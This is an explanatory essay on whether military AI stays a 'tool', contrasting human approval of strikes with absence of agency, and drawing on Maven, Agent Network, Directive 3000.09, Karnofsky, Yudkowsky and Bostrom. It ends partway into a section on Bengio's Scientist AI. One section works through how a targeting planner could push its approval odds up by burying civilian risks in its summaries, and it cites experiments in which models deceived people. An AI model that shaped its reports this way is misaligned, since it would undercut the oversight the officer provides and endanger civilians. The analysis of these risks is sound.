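# Human approval or absence of agency: two meanings of keeping AI a tool, tested on weapons

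## What it could mean for a weapon system to be a tool

The tool principle is the proposal that AI should remain an instrument people use and not become an actor. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version. According to an account on LessWrong, his example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user.

People who want AI to stay a tool can mean two things. On the approval reading, a system is a tool if a person must authorise its consequential outputs before they take effect. On the no-agency reading, a system is a tool only if it does not plan, pursue goals or take initiative, regardless of who approves its outputs. The difference is much clearer with weapons than with a route-finder, because armed forces now use software to find and rank targets while their rules require a person to decide whether to strike.

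Suppose an air headquarters runs software that uses satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to list a hundred possible targets, ranked by importance, with their coordinates. An officer approves or rejects each one, and nobody fires a weapon without that approval. Is the software a tool?

The software is a tool if the test is human approval, because the officer decides. Whether it lacks agency depends on how it produced the list, and very different processes could give the officer the same hundred rows. The software might have compared each image with labelled images of tanks and launchers and sorted the matches by score. Or it might have started from an instruction to blind the enemy's air defences by dawn, worked out which radars mattered most, ordered fresh drone passes over two of them, and rearranged the list when the new pictures came in.

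The example is close to practice. The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven produces a prioritised list that "lands on a commander's desk", in the words of Tech Brew, and does not launch weapons itself. It suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by The Decoder. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Pentagon policy required humans to select every target throughout, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for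 CENTCOM* (2026).

### The kill chain and the loop

Soldiers call the sequence that runs from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. It starts with detecting and identifying something, continues with choosing and approving it as a target, and ends with the strike and an assessment of the damage. Doctrines divide the sequence differently, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting the overall objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They add that the phases loop back on one another and sometimes happen at the same time, and that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

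In the American process, the decision to strike is spread over several people and stages. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, lists six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, together with lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use it to write orders for the units that will fly. Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses damage, so it does part of the work of the intelligence directorate and the weaponeer, as well as some work after the strike.

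The "loop" terms describe a person's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part after activation. None of these terms describes how a target came to be on the screen.

Decision-support systems such as Maven analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action but do not themselves use force. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of these systems: describing (filtering and flagging information), forecasting (predicting enemy troop movements, for instance) and recommending (proposing a target or the best course of action). They contrast decision-support systems with autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. Autonomous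 weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision support can operate in all four phases, although Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting objectives still more an aspiration than a reality.

### Four functions that software can take over

A model from research on cockpits and control rooms helps to identify which parts of a system an approval rule affects. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a system performs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each function separately and to a different degree, so "automated" is a poor description of a whole system.

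In the case of the hundred targets, acquiring information covers pointing the satellites and drones, then collecting and filtering what they record. People could not handle this much data unaided. The US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and an executive at the satellite firm Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. Analysis covers recognising an object as a missile launcher, linking it to an intercepted call and estimating where it will be in an hour. Selecting a decision means choosing which objects to attack and with which weapons. Implementation means releasing the weapon and guiding it.

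Parasuraman and colleagues measure the degree of automation on a ten-step scale that Sheridan had earlier drawn up with William Verplank. At step one the human does everything. At steps two, three and four the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From step seven it acts first and informs the human afterwards, with less obligation to do so at each step, until at step ten it ignores the human. The loop terms fit this scale fairly well. A human in the loop means step five or lower, a human on the loop is roughly step six, and a human out of the loop begins around step seven.

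A rule that forbids the release of any weapon until a person has approved the strike limits the automation of implementation, since the software may not launch on its own. It also limits the automation of decision selection to step five at most. It places no limit on the automation of acquisition and analysis. Software could choose where every drone flies, discard 99 per cent of the images, label everything in the rest and infer who is fighting for whom, all without a person looking, and the officer would still be approving each strike as the rule demands.

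Even within the third function, the rule is loose. It is satisfied whether an officer sees every candidate and picks some, sees only a shortlist, or sees a single name with a button beside it. Ranking can also blur analysis with decision, because one column of scores can combine how likely each candidate is to be a launcher with advice about which to hit first. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same spread using the observe-orient-decide-act loop devised by the American colonel John Boyd. According to the paper, decision-support systems work mostly on observing and orienting, then generate, evaluate and rank options to shorten the deciding.

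Humans may still supervise upstream work in practice. CSIS reports that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that Maven's models attach to objects. But that review applies to a different function, and an army could drop it without breaking a rule that requires only approval before release.

### Authority and agency

The four functions show how much of the work the machine does, but not what kind of machine it is. For example, software can fully automate the analysis of an image either by matching it against stored examples or by forming a plan to find out more. Two axes therefore help separate the two readings of the tool principle.

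Calling a weapon system a tool could mean that it lacks decision authority or that it lacks agency. Decision authority is the power to make a choice take effect. A weapon system has it if force can follow from the system's choice without a person approving that particular use. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by planning, choosing steps and acting with little instruction. Technical accounts differ over how to detect and measure agency, but this definition is enough to tell four cases apart.

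| | Low agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must approve each strike** | A classifier that lists targets for sign-off | A language-model agent that plans a strike package for sign-off |
| **The machine can release force itself** | A radar-homing munition such as the Harpy | A goal-directed system that also fires |

Everything in the top row is a tool on the approval reading, and everything in the left-hand column is a tool on the no-agency reading. On both readings, the listing classifier is a tool and the goal-directed system that fires is not. Each of the other two cases is a tool on one reading but not on the other.

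The Harpy is an Israeli drone that doubles as its own warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there until it detects a radar transmission of the right kind, then dives on the source. No person approves the particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates this capability to the early 1990s and describes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition. Yet the Harpy has only a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and it makes no attempt to work out which radar matters to the battle. Blanchard and Bruun describe such weapons as carrying out a decision that people made in advance. People choose a type of target, and the machine turns that choice into a particular target during the attack. The landmine is an extreme case, since some classify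 it as an autonomous weapon and it can work without any software.

The simpler form of the hundred-target case is a classifier that lists targets. A computer-vision model trained on labelled examples gives each object in an image a label and a degree of confidence, and other software sorts the results. CSIS explains that in Maven, a detected object appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that forces use these systems mainly "to maximize operational efficiency", by generating as many potential high-value targets as possible. That goal is consequential, but it belongs to the people who deploy the classifier. The classifier has no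 aim that carries over from one image to the next, so it does not hold the goal in any sense that would make it an agent.

How far Maven as a whole fits this description is open to dispute. Much of the press coverage of the Iran war centred on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was running inside Maven. Defense One considers this focus a misunderstanding. The parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Claude, on this account, helped to coordinate the other modules without directly recommending targets. If that is right, Maven in early 2026 was mostly a system from the top left of the grid with a conversational front end.

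**The agent that plans.** A language-model agent is a system built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The agent breaks a goal into steps, uses other software to carry them out and revises its plan as results come in. Suppose a planner asks it to make a stretch of coast safe for transport aircraft to cross on Thursday night. The agent searches the intelligence database for radars and missile batteries along the route. It finds that the images of one battery are six weeks old and requests a new drone pass. It checks which munitions are in stock, removes a site from the target list because it is too close to a hospital, and proposes jamming another instead of bombing it. When it learns that a refuelling aircraft is unavailable, it rebuilds the timetable. It then sends an officer a strike package, meaning the targets,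 aircraft, munitions and timings for one coordinated attack, and the officer reads it and signs.

The system in service closest to the imagined case is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. In the Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the same announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, gives the project's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which is consistent with the announcement only if the agents' part in execution stops short of releasing force. Neither description makes clear how much planning the agents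 do. A program that scans feeds and fills in a template of options would sit well to the left of the planner in the imagined case, even if its makers call it an agent. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported at the launch that concerns about the power and governance of software agents persisted.

Existing categories fit this case poorly. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where these systems would fall in the Pentagon's definitions. This is to be expected, because those definitions classify weapons by how they select and engage targets. A planning agent is not a weapon, and the weapons it assigns may be ordinary.

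**The system that plans and fires.** In February 2026 the American company Scout AI (2026) published a film of its Fury system turning a commander's high-level objective into coordinated action by one ground vehicle and several drones. In TechSpot's account, someone entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the plan to models about a tenth of its size aboard the vehicles, which issued their own commands to the steering and flight controls. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint, released its drones and directed them at an unarmed truck. The software cleared one drone to detonate, and the drone destroyed the truck. No human intervened after the command was entered.

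This was a company demonstrating its own product against a test truck in California, so it is good evidence that somebody can build the bottom-right case, but not of how such a system would behave in combat. On Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never said outright that it has none in the field.

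### Both axes are matters of degree

The grid has four boxes because four are easy to think about, and real systems do not keep to them.

Decision authority varies with settings and orders as much as with engineering. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator must order the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the battery engages the selected target by itself. The same launcher and radar therefore move between two rows of the grid when the crew changes mode. Just Security gives a similar example, the Altius drone from the defence company Anduril. The Altius can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with the operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive described an operator who had to make the final decision on each engagement. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a system is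 classified depends more on its configuration, its rules of engagement and who commands it than on anything intrinsic to it.

Authority can also pass from person to machine partway through a single attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets through their own cameras, and detonate on impact. The operators thus left the choice of target within each group to the machine.

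Agency comes in degrees too. The Harpy reacts to one kind of signal. The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets when jamming has cut off its operator. That takes more discrimination than homing on a radar but hardly more planning. Anduril's drones can coordinate in hunting groups. Fury began with a commander's objective and divided up the work. At some point in this range it becomes natural to call a system an agent, and people will disagree about where. Useful questions about any system are how general an instruction it can accept, how many of the intermediate steps it chooses, and whether it changes its plan when something goes wrong.

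A system's agency can change while human approval stays the same. Maven's early models labelled objects in drone video. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, the platform now includes Maven Agent Studio, a tool for setting up interactive assistants that draw on an organisation's own information and tools. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. A commander's approval before a strike can look the same with the early models and with the agent.

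## The case that a human decision to fire makes the system a tool

People who hold the approval reading see an advantage in having a test that works the same way for a simple classifier and a planning agent. Outsiders find it hard to measure how much software plans, but they can check whether weapons ever launch before a person approves. The view draws on Karnofsky's 2012 definition of a tool, and the Pentagon drew a similar line for weapons that year.

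### One calculation with two endings

Karnofsky made his distinction while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group trying to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. He thought the group had assumed that such an AI would act on its own. A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the argument.

He reduces both kinds of system to two instructions. The first, which they share, is to work out which action would score highest on some measure, given existing data. An agent's second instruction is to carry out that action, while a tool's is to present it to the user in an understandable form, along with its probable intermediate results and some other actions that also score well.

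In Google Maps, the actions are routes, the measure combines distance with likely traffic, and the data are the map and the traffic reports. The software scores several routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike it can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the suggestion. A self-driving car could run the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky considers Google Maps far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, so by his definition a system can be very good at planning and still be a tool.

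Karnofsky's case for building tools depends on how easily programmers can replace the instruction "execute" with "display". In most software they can do this because they can separate the scoring of options from whatever happens next. His example was Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It answered aloud on television, but it could instead have shown its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He expected a highly capable AI that worked this way to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

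The definition also applies to the example of the hundred targets. P could be the expected damage to the enemy's air defences by dawn, D the images and intercepted signals, and A an ordered series of strikes. The software is a tool if it shows an officer the series, its likely consequences and the runners-up, and an agent if it sends the series to the launchers. This holds even in the version of the example where the software was instructed to blind the air defences and worked out which radars mattered, because all of that reasoning belongs to the first step.

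The fresh drone passes are harder to reconcile with calling the system a tool. Some people objected to Karnofsky that a system would need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a way of acting in the world. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting them and explain why, and its designers could also allow it a short list of safe, predetermined ways to collect more. He expected people to stop reviewing some of these requests once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended. On this account, software that redirects drones without asking can still be a tool if people have deliberately given it that permission. This large concession lets people withdraw from much of the upstream work.

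Displaying a plan can also be only a small step from executing it. One commenter on the post sketched a program that works out how to bring about peace on earth, reports its leading action and invites the user to press Enter. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* objects that a user can judge a complicated plan only as well as the tool summarizes it, and that a badly designed summary could describe a massacre as a cure. Karnofsky answered that a tool has no overarching aim, so it may misread a question but has no reason to deceive anyone. But this answer assumes that the software has no goals, which is the no-agency reading. It therefore can't support calling a goal-directed planner a tool because an officer signs its plans.

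### How American policy draws the line

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The directive classifies weapon systems by what the operator does.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. The 2012 text had "a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, but the change matters little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only the "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator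 has chosen.

Neither definition mentions AI. When the Pentagon reissued the directive, an official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected some autonomous weapons to contain no AI. Both definitions would apply unchanged if a weapon's software became far more capable.

The glossary also lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, on condition that the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets.

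| Function the weapon may automate | In the case of the hundred targets |
|---|---|
| Acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets | Finding a launcher in the images and following it |
| Cueing potential targets to operators | Putting the launcher on the officer's screen |
| Prioritising selected targets | Deciding which of the approved launchers to hit first |
| Timing when to fire | Choosing the moment of release |
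| Terminal guidance | Steering the missile on its final approach |

The list is not exhaustive, but its wording on priorities covers only ranking targets that the operator has already selected. Software that ranks candidates before the officer has chosen any, as in the example, would have to qualify as cueing or as an unlisted function. It may also fall outside the directive altogether, because the directive applies only to weapon systems and a program that produces lists is arguably not one. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right.

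The operator may select a group instead of a single object, but the directive limits how broad the group can be. Just Security takes the directive's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, as a hint that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The directive's text actually rules out a general class of targets, and even a specific model of tank, as a target group. The Harpy, which waits for any radar of the right kind, therefore counts as autonomous. A homing missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely the missile will find only the targets they chose.

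#### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), for instance, anticipated a revision that might keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". Under the directive, designers must build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

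The Pentagon can therefore approve a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second review is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

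American policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that autonomous weapons face, because an operator selects the targets. This explains how Pentagon policy could require people to select every target in Iran even though the directive contains no general rule requiring this. A force that uses only semi-autonomous weapons must have an operator select the targets, since using the weapons any other way would need separate approval.

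#### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House 2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum specifies little about the update except that it should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill the same month to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, which he would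 have had less reason to propose if the directive already guaranteed this.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, matching the early-September deadline reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By early December no revised directive had been published, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the Pentagon's position. Meanwhile the department has been building an organisation to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives a new headquarters for drones and robots until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operating capability.

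### Why a veto might be enough

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general in the US Air Force, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The same distinction applies to a commander's staff, who find targets and shape what the commander sees but are not in command. If software takes over part of that work and the commander still decides, it is hard to see why the software would be in control.

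The staff comparison is limited because staff officers are themselves accountable, and a commander can ask the weaponeer why one target went on the list and another did not. So the comparison works best where the software's recommendations come with reasons that someone can examine. Under the directive, the people concerned should be able to inspect and explain the technology and its data, but this applies only to weapon systems.

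The central argument for approval is that it makes every strike depend causally on an officer's consent. The officer's veto can remove strikes from the software's list but cannot add any. If the software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the officer catches 6 of the 10 errors, 4 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 10. In general, if the software proposes N targets, a share e of them is wrong, and the officer catches a share c of the errors, the number of wrong strikes is N × e × (1 − c). This is never more than N × e, the number that would go ahead with no officer.

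The officer does not need to know what went wrong to refuse a strike. Just Security lists hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment among the weaknesses of autonomous systems. An officer who recognises a school on the screen can refuse the strike whether it was targeted because of a blurred image, an enemy hacker or a bad plan. The officer can also refuse strikes proposed by software with a great deal of agency, which is why people who hold this view are relatively untroubled by planning agents.

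The arithmetic assumes that the officer catches a meaningful share of wrong strikes (c) and that the number of proposals (N) stays fixed. If c is close to zero, the veto removes almost nothing, and researchers have studied whether people who approve a machine's recommendations do more than wave them through. N may also rise, because a headquarters that feels safe when an officer checks every strike might accept 300 proposals where it would have trusted unsupervised software with only 100. At the same rates of error and detection, 12 wrong strikes would follow, compared with 10 from the unsupervised software. A defender can fairly reply that people chose the higher number, which preserves the claim that the software is a tool but does not prevent the additional wrong strikes.

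Approval also means that a particular person can be held responsible for each strike. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Unlike a missile, the person who approved a strike can tell an investigator what they saw and why they agreed to it.

Just Security gives an example in which the human decision is out of date by the time of the attack. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Defenders of the approval reading can use this case to argue for a more specific approval closer to the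 moment of attack. The example also shows that approving an attack makes a commander clearly responsible only for what they could have had in mind at the time.

A requirement for human approval is easy to state, and an inspector can check it by looking at logs and launch controls. A limit on how much the software may plan would need an agreed measure of planning. Supporters of the approval requirement also expect governments to accept it, because it lets them keep their software and requires only what most of them say they already do.

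Recent diplomacy gives little support to that expectation. According to Just Security, the United Nations set a goal in 2023 of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and the talks stalled partly over definitions. The Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026) reported in September, in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, that a draft of the UN rules no longer required a human to check the target before a strike. Its headline attributed the weaker rules to the United States and Russia. The approval rule's simplicity may even make it harder to adopt, because a government that wants freedom of action will find a clear requirement harder to sign than a standard of "appropriate" judgment. Governments might resist a limit on planning software even more strongly, but that would only make the approval rule the less unpopular of the two.

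In Karnofsky's scheme, nearly all of the software's usefulness comes from the first step, calculating the best action, and most of the danger comes from the second, carrying it out. Requiring an officer's approval keeps the calculation and adds only the time the officer takes to decide.

When dozens of missiles are heading for a ship, a crew that has to approve each interception may lose the ship. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases, crewed vessels or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, so long as the targets are objects and not people. A defender of the approval reading can agree that such a weapon is justified and still deny that it is a tool.

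### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep a similar limit in its contract with the Pentagon. On 9 January Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

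The surveillance safeguard has nothing to do with whether a weapon is a tool. The other safeguard sets its limit roughly where the approval reading would, at strikes that no person decides on. Anthropic's objection was much narrower than a refusal to take part in war. Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began, during the dispute.

The Pentagon may have insisted on "any lawful use" because it thought that elected officials and commanders should set the limits, not because it wanted Claude to fire weapons unsupervised. The directive's reviews would still have applied to any autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore at least as much about who may set the limits as about what they should be.

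The government then made its position general policy. In May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies. NSPM-11 followed in June. It instructs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agencies to terminate, as far as the law allows, contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, and lets them grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. A law firm's client briefing, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), describes the memorandum a little more broadly, as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit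 government use of their products.

If suppliers cannot use contracts to keep a human decision in place, the task falls to the directive and the officials who apply it. Those officials may require a human decision for a given weapon, but the 2023 text does not oblige them to.

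## The case that a tool is software without goals or plans of its own

Karnofsky thought that a powerful AI becomes dangerous mainly when it acts. People who hold the no-agency reading worry about the step before, when the software works out what should happen. Software that searches thousands of possible plans for the one that best fits a badly described goal may return a terrible plan, and having a person carry it out doesn't make it better. An officer's veto helps only if the officer can see what is wrong. On this view, an officer who signs a planning agent's strike packages is like a commander with a brilliant chief of staff whom nobody can question, and the signature doesn't make the agent a tool.

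### Yudkowsky's answer to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", where an oracle is a system that only answers questions. He did not argue that AI should have no goals, but supporters of the no-agency reading can use his reasons for doubting that software is safe just because it only suggests plans.

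Karnofsky also wrote his definition of a tool as a short program. According to Yudkowsky, the program leaves four components unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, choosing a plan without checking every possibility, and explaining the plan to the user. Any of these can fail before anyone acts on the plan.

Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky would have built it with A*, a standard method that explores the most promising routes first, or with a faster variant that only guarantees a route within a known factor of the best one. The answer then depends on the search method as well as on the goal. The method matters more when the problem is harder. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position of the Rubik's Cube needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer, although anyone can count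 the moves in a given solution. At best, a general planner would return a good plan that was easy to find with its method. Two planners with the same instruction to blind the enemy's air defences could therefore propose quite different strikes, and the officer couldn't tell from either list which better options the search had missed.

Explaining the plan may be harder still. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why they had to move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences. Scoring plans partly on whether the user understands them could go wrong, as Yudkowsky shows with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the planner replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. If designers score plans on how good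 the outcome is instead of how accurate the explanation is, the planner may do best by telling the user something false. Yudkowsky concludes that the instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English", because it sounds safe but nobody has turned it into a safe algorithm.

These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky says that no particular failure is certain. He also admits that he tried to state precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and made little progress. His reply gives good reasons to doubt a veto over complicated plans, but doesn't show that the veto is worthless.

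### Bostrom on oracles, genies and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts possible advanced AIs into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for commands. A tool is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way.

One variant of the genie fits the approval reading almost exactly. Before it carries out a command, it shows the user a preview of the likely results and waits for confirmation. Bostrom points out that designers could give a sovereign the same feature. A confirmation step therefore doesn't determine what type of AI a machine is, because designers can add one to almost any machine, including a sovereign, the type that most worries people who want AI to stay a tool.

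Bostrom doesn't think calling software a tool settles much. Ordinary software is fairly predictable because programmers already know how to solve the problem and write down the steps. Software for problems nobody knows how to solve has to search for solutions, and a powerful search may find one that meets the formal criterion in a way nobody intended. A sophisticated search may also need managing, and software that plans its own search, for example by obtaining more computing power, starts to behave like an agent although nobody set out to build one. Some readers of Bostrom's book reply that software that acts only when asked is still safer than software that acts unprompted. That seems right, but these readers are arguing for restricting when software acts, and they concede that the search itself may be goal-directed.

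Bostrom is more hopeful about oracles when answers are hard to find but easy to check, because even an untrustworthy oracle is useful then. Some targeting questions are like this. An officer with a clear photograph can often check whether it shows a launcher. But a planning agent's proposal would depend on claims that are much harder to check, such as that losing five particular radars would blind a whole network by dawn.

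### How a planner can come to optimise for consent

Suppose someone instructs planning software to achieve something in the world, and an officer must approve each plan. A rejected plan achieves nothing, so if the software can predict the officer's decisions, it will treat approval as another condition for success. It will give lower scores to plans the officer would probably reject, just as it does to plans that need unavailable aircraft.

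Suppose the software scores each plan by multiplying the chance that the officer approves it (a) by the percentage of the enemy's radar coverage that the strikes would remove (v). Plan A bombs the radars outside the towns and jams the rest, removing 60 per cent of the coverage. Plan B bombs every radar, including one beside an apartment block, and removes 90 per cent. If the summary mentions the apartments, the officer approves plan B only three times in ten.

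| What the officer reads | Chance of approval (a) | Value (v) | Score (a × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with a full summary | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| Plan B, with a full summary | 0.3 | 90 | 27 |
| Plan B, with the apartments mentioned only in an annex | 0.8 | 90 | 72 |

If the software can't alter the summaries, it proposes plan A. This is a good result, and it supports the approval reading. The officer's known standards have improved the plan before anyone reads it, as a commander's standards improve the staff's work. Software with no model of the officer would have proposed plan B, because 90 is more than 60, and left the officer to refuse it.

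The trouble starts when the software also chooses the wording. With the vague summary, plan B scores 72 and beats plan A's 54. It wins whenever its chance of approval is above 0.6, since 0.6 × 90 = 54. The score doesn't measure whether the officer understood the plan. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive, as long as the score rises when the officer says yes and the software can choose what to put on the screen.

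This undermines the arithmetic that makes a veto look reassuring, which treats the share c of wrong strikes that the officer catches as a fixed property of the officer. Here the officer refuses plan B seven times in ten after reading the full summary and twice in ten after reading the vague one. If 10 proposals in 100 are like plan B, three of them go ahead with full summaries and eight with vague ones. Without an officer, all ten would go ahead, so the veto still helps. But the software now has a large influence on c, and it is likely to get better at lowering c as it becomes more capable.

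#### What has to be true of the system

The mechanism requires that the system's score depend on what happens in the world after the officer decides. The system must also have options that can change the officer's response, such as the wording, the order of the list or the choice of images, and it must be able to predict how the officer will respond to each. Its search must be good enough to find the options that work.

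A designer can stop the mechanism by removing one of these features, for example by scoring every plan as if the officer had already approved it, which sets a to 1. The software would then propose plan B with a standard summary, and the officer would refuse it seven times in ten. Software built like this still plans, so the argument supports a ban only on planners whose scores improve when people consent.

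This is harder to guarantee in practice, because the approval term can get into the score without anyone writing it. If a company trains a planning model on past strike packages and rewards it for resembling those that officers accepted, training will reinforce whatever got packages accepted, possibly including summaries that left something out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models deceived people when deception helped them reach a goal. These are good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but they tested general-purpose models in artificial situations, so they don't show how often a targeting system would do the same.

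None of this applies to a plain image classifier. It is trained to match the labels that human annotators gave to images, and what an officer later does with a label doesn't affect that training. It doesn't compare plans or write summaries. It gives the same image the same label and the same confidence whether the officer on duty is strict or lenient. It may be badly wrong, but its mistakes don't shift towards what the officer will accept. The exception is a classifier trained with officers' approvals as its labels, which would reproduce the officers' blind spots, although it still wouldn't search for ways round their objections.

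### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues propose in a 2025 paper to build very capable AI without giving it goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, has two components.

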